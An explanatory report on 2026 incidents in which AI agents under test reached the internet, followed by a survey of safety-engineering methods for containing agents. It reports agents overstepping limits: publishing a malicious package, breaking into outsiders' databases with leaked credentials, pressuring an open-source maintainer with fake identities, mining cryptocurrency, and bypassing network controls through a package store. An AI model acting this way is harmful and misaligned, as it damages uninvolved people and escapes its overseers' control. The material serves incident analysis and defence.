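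In its exercise, *Claude Mythos 5* found a document with instructions for employees to install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get code. The model published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it during the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of the systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

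Before publishing, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the actual run, the model clearly acknowledged this in only about 1% of its steps.

When signs of a real system were added at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately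 before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

An internal research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into systems belonging to outsiders. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic found this encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. The model behaved much better when it had a command that let it abandon a broken task without penalty, which it always used within four steps of finding its target gone.

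In the January incident, too, the model could not end its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. In the meantime it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and has not run resampling experiments on it.

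### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled about their surroundings and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

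On September 9, Anthropic changed its explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and their recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

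Both accounts describe the misleading instructions, the open connection and the break-ins. They differ only in their explanation. The later explanation has better support because it draws on what the models did when researchers varied the evidence in replays. But the replays used invented responses from the outside world, and many started after the model had already begun to misbehave, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended, so the September diagnosis adds a second cause to the first.

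The company reports some improvement in later models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

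Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's. The agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows employees to share confidential information.

### The British test, where access was deliberate

AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose and, according to its *Incident Report*, had also disabled some safety filters. The test ran from July 25 to 28. It began four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had not yet announced why it stopped them.

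The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the actions came from ten of those attempts, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. They also created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

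The connection was part of the design, so a misconfigured network cannot explain these actions. In October, the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, an unambiguous statement that the host was real had stopped the same model from carrying out its original plan. The scenarios differed in many ways, but the two results suggest that developers cannot count on such a warning to stop a model.

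### Meta, Google and Alibaba

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Alibaba had already described unauthorised network use during training in *Let It Flow* (2025), its paper on an agent model called ROME. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers, and the team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a bad setting or an outside attack. When they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the agent was responsible. It had opened a connection to an outside address and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks included neither.

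## Analysing hazards before connecting, and what safety standards assume

The break-ins of 2026 started from ordinary weaknesses, such as a package store that agents could take over and an open connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor had noticed. Engineers working on chemical plants and aircraft follow set procedures to find weaknesses before anything starts running. The most general procedure comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Several industries have derived their own versions of the standard.

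### From defining the system to grading its protection

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), repeats the standard's main definitions. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Data theft fits these definitions poorly, so a company connecting an agent to a network has to add it to the list of harms.

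Engineers begin by defining the system, its intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. The hazards they find depend on what they include in the system. For example, an analysis that covered only Anthropic's own software could have missed the open connection in its contractor's test environments.

Next they list the hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if each flow or signal departed from its intended value. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists prompts for these discussions, including "more", "reverse", "late" and "other than". For an agent's outbound traffic, the team would use "other than" to ask what happens if a request goes to the wrong machine. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives.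 A fault tree, for example, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from a first failure.

For each hazard, engineers estimate how often it will arise and how bad the result could be. They use failure records where these exist and expert judgement otherwise. Someone then has to decide what accident rate is tolerable, which is partly a value judgement. Regulators often set or review that rate for a chemical plant, but Hugging Face had no say in how much risk OpenAI's tests posed to it.

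If the estimated risk is too high, IEC 61508 recommends a safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Running a test with no route to the internet would be a safer design. If the test needs a route, engineers add safety functions, which are separate mechanisms whose only purpose is to bring the system to a safe state or keep it there. They assign each one a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how often it is allowed to fail.

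| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of the related machinery standard, gives the same hourly figures for the first three levels and applies them to random hardware failures. A SIL describes one safety function, such as an automatic shut-off valve, so calling a whole factory or an AI agent "SIL 2" makes no sense.

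### Multiplying the layers

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to find out how much protection a hazard needs. They multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each protective layer fails. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the first book on the method to a 1997 workshop.

Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), a set of training slides, gives the example of an industrial process that loses its cooling water four times a year. An accident follows only if the process design can't cope (probability 0.004), the operator fails to respond (0.15), the relief valve fails (0.1) and the escaping material meets a source of ignition (0.3). The expected frequency is

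4 × 0.004 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000072 accidents a year,

or about one every 14,000 years. Suppose the tolerable rate is one in 100,000 years, which is 0.00001 a year. The plant then needs another layer that fails no more than 0.00001 ÷ 0.000072 ≈ 0.14 of the time. Any SIL 1 function would be good enough.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If engineers know nothing about how the failures are related, they can safely count only the most reliable layer, because the layers can't all fail at once more often than that one fails. The accident frequency could then be as high as 4 × 0.004 = 0.016 a year (about one every 60 years), more than 200 times the first estimate. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a petrol overfill in which the protection system depended on the ordinary control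 system and failed along with it, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### System-theoretic process analysis

A layer calculation starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to also cover accidents in which every part works as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises its steps. The analyst identifies the losses to avoid, then the hazards that could lead to them, then the unsafe control actions that could create those hazards, and writes constraints to prevent them.

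In this method, a controller is anything that commands another part of the system and receives information back, so it can be a program, an operator or a manager. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that creates a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let one last too long or end too soon.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. They reconstructed the set-up from public documents and modelled three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. One hazard was that the safeguards might not match what the model could do. One unsafe control action was ordering the agent's shutdown too late, after it had done something harmful. This could happen,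 they wrote, if the company's procedure for deciding was too slow, or if a warning was delayed or lost before it reached the people who could act on it.

Carlucci and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, before OpenAI's slow response to the July 19 alert. They had described that kind of delay without knowing which software flaw the agents would use.

The same method works for any agent with outbound access. The losses include damage to outsiders' computers and exposure of their data, and the main hazard is that the agent can reach a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. The analyst then examines each way that people and software control the run.

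| Unsafe control action | Example with an outbound connection | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command never comes | Staff see forbidden traffic and leave the run going | OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that stopping was unnecessary |
| A command creates a hazard | Staff restart the tests before they have closed every way out | OpenAI restarted on July 7, and agents were online within a day |
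| A command comes too late | Staff order a stop after the damage has begun | Agents read 956 stored passwords and keys after the July 19 alert |
| A command lasts too long | A run continues after its practice target has disappeared | An Anthropic research model lost its target and broke into outsiders' systems |

Each row can become a constraint, for instance that a run must stop automatically when its target disappears. The last column is easy to fill in afterwards, but the second can be filled in beforehand because it needs only a description of who controls what. But Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts applying STPA to the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They also used a language model to propose scenarios, which may have skewed the ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such AI-assisted tools and finds further hazards,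 such as a tool emailing its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) went further by turning the results of an STPA-style analysis into rules that software could enforce. In their example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people affected. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent mentions the treatment to colleagues while rescheduling a meeting, even though nobody has attacked the agent and no tool has malfunctioned.

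The team listed the people affected, what each of them valued and how the agent could harm it. From this they derived rules, such as a ban on emailing private details of an event to anyone not attending. They propose that a program separate from the agent check every tool call before it runs. In a mathematical model of the system, an automated search found ways to leak private data only when the rules were absent. The search covered sequences up to a fixed length, and the team had not yet built the checking program for a real agent. They chose an agent with a narrow job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

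### The assumptions that open-ended systems break

Conventional safety engineering assumes a complete specification. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning the training data largely replaces that specification, so testers can't trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. If the goals are vague, it may be unclear what the safety function has to achieve. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that nobody can list an agent's possible failures when designing it. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but engineers can still specify limits on the agent. For example, they can write a complete list of the three servers it may contact without knowing what it will try to do with them.

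Safety approval also assumes that the design in use is the one the engineers tested. TR 5469 warns that if a system keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers verified. Carlucci and colleagues describe a sudden version of the same problem, in which a company upgrades its model overnight while its monitoring remains tuned to the old one, and a slower one, in which staff add exceptions to the permissions and delete alarm rules that have never caught anything. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken several safeguards.

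The failure rates behind the SIL table suit hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software faults are usually systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same failure every time. IEC 61508 deals with these mainly by requiring careful development methods. A learned system has systematic faults too, and every copy of a model shares them. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board were copies of one model, so their failures were not independent evidence.

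Unlike a relief valve, an agent may look for a way round the rest of the safety system. In the cooling example, the initiating event happens four times a year whatever the protective layers do, but an agent trying to get past a barrier can choose how often to try. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of attempts, which would put it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is higher in practice because real attempts aren't independent. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about phishing, where an attacker's first hundred failures help in designing the next attempt. OpenAI's agents could also learn from each other's failures.

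TR 5469 describes some of this behaviour, such as a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people and so follows them around, missing what happens elsewhere. It also warns that software which experiments at random while still connected to a dangerous process can be at least as dangerous as a robot. But it leaves the control of deliberate cyberattacks to other standards, and HAZOP isn't designed with an opponent in mind either. Engineers therefore have to combine hazard analysis with computer security, whose practitioners have always assumed that someone will keep looking for a way in.

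### How the standards have responded

TR 5469, published in January 2024, contains advice rather than requirements. It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions and offers a scheme for deciding where AI might be acceptable. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can do so with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A second scale runs from level A, where the AI is part of a working safety system, to level D, where separation prevents it from affecting any safety function.

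The scheme allows a system to keep learning in service only at level D, and it gives a sandbox as an example of suitable separation. An open-ended agent therefore fits most easily at level D, but only while the sandbox contains it. Once OpenAI's agents had taken control of the package store, which was part of their containment, an analyst could no longer have placed them at level D.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440), will contain requirements. It began as a single document, but on May 6, 2024, the committee deleted that project and ISO/IEC registered the first part of a new series. BSI, the British standards body, reports that experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry for the first part, companies are supposed to use it alongside existing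 safety standards. Progress has been slow, and ISO/IEC did not close the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives worked examples, until April 11, 2026.

Carmakers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers the evidence a manufacturer needs to argue that the whole system is safe. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues examined how well it suits large language models and found only a few short sections on whether a system's behaviour matches human values and intentions. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also has little control over how the AI company trained it, whereas in traditional safety practice the manufacturer is expected to oversee everything from the data onwards.

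Feakins and colleagues then ran four language models in an open-source program that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. They gave each model 30 commands for driving on a highway, crossing an intersection or parking. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. The refusal seems to have come from overrefusal, some chatbots' tendency to refuse harmless requests, so training that makes a chatbot more cautious might make a car less safe. The experiment shows that such failures occur, but not how common they would be on the road. International vehicle rules are further behind. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a United Nations working group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in June and asked for another year to submit a formal document, until June 2027.

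Aviation regulators have mostly postponed the question of AI that keeps learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their safety separately. A manufacturer can improve a frozen model, but must treat the new version as a design change and show again that it is safe.

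The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more flexible about medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

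The FDA's approach works for changes that someone can describe beforehand, but nobody had described the instructions that the OpenClaw agent added to its own configuration file. A developer could still use the idea by setting limits in advance, for example by letting an agent revise its notes but never its permissions.

### Whether the methods suit general-purpose agents

Touzet and colleagues argue that nuclear power and aviation became much safer partly because they made risk modelling routine. They say AI developers tend to measure what a model can do without working out how that ability could lead to harm. A high score on a hacking benchmark is one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on what the model can access, what it tends to do and whether anyone would stop it.

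*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It finds inadequate human oversight and too little monitoring of running agents in all four. It proposes a shared system of graded certification, similar to those in aviation and the car industry.

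Bensalem and colleagues suggest how to combine safeguards without assuming that they are independent. In their design, the agent is safe only if three checks hold: one on its plan, one on its surroundings and one on its actions as it carries them out. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however the failures are related. For example, if each check holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time. Using this bound requires measuring the three probabilities, which they count among the unsolved problems because an agent's past runs aren't independent samples of its future behaviour.

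A sceptic would say that the numbers for a general-purpose agent would be invented. Carlucci and colleagues note that there have been no catastrophic losses of control from which to calculate a rate, and that tests of what models tend to do are immature. They chose not to rank their hazards because estimates from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

Established industries have also had trouble calculating risk. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended that companies use commonly agreed methods to assess safety integrity levels, as HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts. Reviewers of the industry's calculations then found weak data and inconsistent treatment of protection layers that depended on each other.

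Touzet and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to estimate carefully and to state how uncertain the estimate is. They recommend training a varied panel of experts to judge probabilities, recording ranges instead of single figures, running thousands of simulated trials across those ranges, and then updating the result as tests and incidents provide new evidence. They also warn that people trust a number too readily because it looks precise.

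This reply is fairly convincing for decisions that don't depend on the exact figure. Aqua Energy Expo describes layer analysis as working in orders of magnitude, which is often precise enough. Anthropic had 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. Even if the chance of a break-in had been one in 100,000 per run, the company should have expected 1.4 break-ins. An expert unsure whether the true figure was ten times higher would still have had good reason to recommend checking the connection first.

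The reply is weaker when a developer uses a very low estimate to justify leaving out a safeguard, since a small error about independence can make the estimate hundreds of times too low. Developers also have better evidence than outsiders. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online without permission, so the company could have used its own records to begin estimating the likelihood of that initiating event.

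## Limiting access to networks and accounts

IEC 61508 prioritizes a safer design over added guards. For an agent, a safer design mostly means less access, so engineers should decide what the agent can reach before they decide how to monitor it. Each restriction makes the agent less useful or a test less realistic, some far more than others.

### Whether the task needs outside access

Many tasks need no network access. An agent fixing a bug needs the program, its tests and the packages it depends on, and engineers can copy all of these into the sandbox beforehand. Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators, published on August 31, 2026, make isolation the default for cybersecurity tests. The sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written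 jointly by six security agencies from five countries, suggests first considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

Isolated tests are somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would have the internet, and they may underestimate what a model could do with it. Cutting the connection can also accidentally make a task impossible, as happened in May with OpenAI's spreadsheet task, whose files were online. Agents that can't complete a task often look for another way to finish it, so Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. Engineers who remove a connection have to check each task and replace whatever the connection provided.

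### A cached copy or a short list of destinations

If a task needs web pages, engineers can save copies and serve them from inside the sandbox. The agent can then read those pages but can't post anything, log in or open a page that nobody saved. This works well for research questions and makes tests repeatable, since every run uses the same pages. It doesn't work for tasks that need a live site, such as booking a flight.

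The copy has to be separate from the live internet. OpenAI's research environment already had a service called WebCache, which let some runs fetch internet content under central controls. According to OpenAI, the agents that created a repository on Hugging Face on May 26 did so through WebCache. A service that forwards a request to change something on another company's website is a live connection, even if it is called a cache.

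When a task needs live services, engineers can write an allowlist of destinations the agent may contact and block everything else. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written by the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, recommends a strict allowlist where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. It is meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents.

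Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed sites, because a coding agent will stop when it needs a package from a site that isn't on it. An agent that compares prices across the web can't work from a short list, but engineers can let it read widely and limit its logins and payments to a few sites.

A short list can still be dangerous if one of its entries passes requests on to other places, as OpenAI's package store did.

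### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often has to use a service that requires a password or key. It can send its request to a gateway outside the sandbox, which checks the request, adds the key and passes it on. The agent can then use the service without holding a key that it could copy or share. Anthropic asks evaluators to do this even with the key to the model's own service.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and using credentials that expire when the job is complete. They warn against sharing keys between agents, the practice that made OpenAI's first message board possible. Separate logins also show which agent made each request, but they take more work to issue and withdraw. A job that outlasts its credential fails partway through. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines, not specific to AI, on protecting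 access tokens, which let software use an account.

OpenAI's agents also used credentials that other people had left exposed online. Only limits on network access could have stopped this, because keeping a company's own credentials out of reach doesn't protect anyone else's.

### The fewest permissions that suffice

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. Each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. In one example from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent broad power to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agent needs permission to install software, but it doesn't need access to the logs.

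The guidance also recommends checking permissions at each request, since a decision that was right when the agent started may be wrong later. It says agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

Companies often grant agents too much access because an agent with narrow permissions keeps stopping, and somebody has to work out what it was missing. But even careful permissions have limits, as Anthropic explained in its March submission to NIST. An agent with no access to the personnel system might work out people's salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read. Another agent, told to delete emails from the last month and from a particular person, might delete every email in either group when the user meant only those in both. That agent needed permission to delete emails, so the remaining protection is to limit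 how much it can delete or to make the deletion reversible.

### Limits on spending and on actions that cannot be undone

A spending cap limits losses whatever the reason for an agent's mistake. An agent that pays with a prepaid card holding $50 can lose at most $50. The cap should be built into the account, because an agent may lose or ignore a written instruction, as the OpenClaw agent did with its user's inbox.

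Engineers can cap requests, computing power and running time in the same way. OpenAI's agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so a shorter time limit would probably have reduced the number that joined. It would also have hidden what the models could do with more time.

Irreversible actions are harder to limit because they are not always easy to recognise. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while booking gym classes in Australia, removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not put the customer back. Few engineers would have thought to list removing someone from a waiting list as a dangerous action.

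The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions where an error could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, opening an outbound connection or deleting critical records. It adds that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval causes delays, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them. It is often easier to make the action reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a holding folder for a month or saving emails as drafts.

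### Checking the boundary before every run

A simple check could have detected the open connection in Anthropic's test environments. Before the agent starts, a short program inside the sandbox tries to connect to several addresses that should be unreachable, and the run begins only if every attempt fails. If this takes ten seconds, it adds less than 2% to a ten-minute run.

One check at the start of a project isn't enough. OpenAI explains that gaps can come from human error, from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a change by someone who doesn't realise it affects security. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

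This kind of check finds an open connection but not an undiscovered flaw in a closed one. Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. They should do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise using AI for such tests only where a model that goes beyond its task could not harm critical systems.

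### Shared services as part of the boundary

On July 9, an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet directly, and the company's outbound network controls blocked it as designed. The agent then got around the controls and reached the internet through the package store.

The boundary therefore has to include every system the agent can send requests to, and everything those systems can reach in turn. Package stores, caches, login services, private links to other networks and contractors' equipment can all give an agent indirect access.

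NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that, where possible, engineers build infrastructure for a single run and then discard it. If a package store exists for only one run, an agent can't use it to leave a message for the next agent. However, companies share services to save money and time, and thousands of separate package stores would be slow to set up. A read-only collection of approved packages is a cheaper compromise, but agents then can't install anything that engineers forgot to include.

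### The arithmetic of layered protection

Defence in depth means using several protective layers, so that one failure does not cause harm. Suppose an agent's traffic has to get past two layers, and each fails once in every 100 demands (occasions when it has to work). If the failures are independent, both layers fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a stolen administrator password that controls both. These shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The other 95% remain independent and coincide with probability (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009. The total is

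0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about once in 1,700 demands.

That is about six times the first figure, and most of it comes from the shared failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 |
| 5% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 480 |
| All | 100 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps. If all three layers failed independently, the joint failure rate would be one in a million. With the 5% common cause, it falls only to about one in 2,000, because the stolen password defeats all three. Keeping two layers and halving the common share to 2.5% lowers the rate further, to about one in 2,900. Engineers would do better to separate the existing layers, for instance by using different software and administrator accounts, than to add another that depends on the same password.

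If each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks tested both layers once, a full run would produce an average of 0.09 joint failures with independent layers and 0.53 with the common cause. The 5% is only an illustration, and it may be too low for agents that search for a shared weakness. OpenAI's package store was such a weakness because many runs depended on it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had already spent much of the spring strengthening its own systems. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This work did not cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies.

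The August practices are meant to close that gap. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices, and says it follows them internally. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope.

Every prompt must also state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Evaluators should write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, it can lead a model to treat a real website as part of the simulation. Evaluators should still use a sealed sandbox, because bans and warnings had mixed results in the replays.

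OpenAI's redesign focuses on the network. Before July, network restrictions varied between runs, and the company says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The new design assumes that agents may take over any single run, service or computer. High-risk runs get no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cache when a specific task needs it. Other research can fetch live pages only on a case-by-case basis.

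High-risk code must also run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the code from the physical machine. One set of network controls operates at the sandbox and an independent set operates at the surrounding cluster. Neither the agents nor a compromised service should be able to change these controls. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. In August it described much of this as work in progress. Whether the two sets of controls are independent depends partly on who can administer them and what software they share.

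### Which precautions were already standard

| Precaution | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, August | NIST, NSA and CISA, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Human approval for outbound access | None by default, except to the model's own service | Approved destinations only | Strict allowlist where possible |
| Credentials | Separate identities and expiring credentials | Keys outside the sandbox | No shared package-store login in new runs | Credential management, listed as established practice |
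| Layers | Several overlapping controls | Several, after relying largely on one | Two separate network layers | Defence in depth, listed as established practice |
| Checks | Regular tests of whether agents can bypass safeguards | Before every evaluation | Regular automated tests | Tests by people and AI before use |
| Stated scope | Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Limits in every prompt | Prompt rules among the conditions for restarting models | Instructions that state the task's limits |

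Most of these precautions were standard before the incidents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on May 1, ten weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that companies and other organisations that wrote to NIST that March most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls on agents while they run. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still applied to agents but needed adapting.

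The May guidance addresses developers, although a developer could object, with some justification, that it was written mainly for agents' users and that its examples often involve a malicious outsider. It recommends training agents in simulated, controlled environments. It also warns that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, and recommends testing whether they can get past communication barriers.

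The clearest additions since May are Anthropic's requirement that tasks be solvable and its advice on how to word limits. The October guidance, which is voluntary like the May guidance, gives more detail on hidden communication between agents and advises engineers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

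## Limiting control over physical machines

Blocking an agent's outbound traffic does not stop a robot arm it controls from injuring someone. Machine builders have long followed the rule that the part that prevents injury should be simple, separate from the part that runs the machine, and able to override it. For example, an interlock on a guard door cuts power to the motor when someone opens the door, whatever the control program is doing.

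The safety part needs to be simple because engineers have to check it more thoroughly than anything else. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) describes the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada, where the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with a program's size, so merging the two would have made the safety code far harder to verify. Canadian regulations require plants to keep safety and control systems separate. Wassyng and colleagues noted that pressure to relax this kind of rule was coming from manufacturers, not regulators.

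### The Simplex architecture

Nobody can verify a large learned controller line by line. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use one anyway, as long as they can verify something simpler that runs beside it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items on a list but can't add, delete or change any. If it finishes on time and a short check confirms the order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

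With a machine, it is often impossible to check whether a command is the right one. Engineers can still check whether the backup could recover from the result. For a learned controller, the sequence is as follows:

1. The controller proposes a command, such as moving an arm to the left at one metre a second.
2. A monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to and compares it with fixed limits.
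3. If the backup could still make the machine safe from that state, a switch passes the command on.
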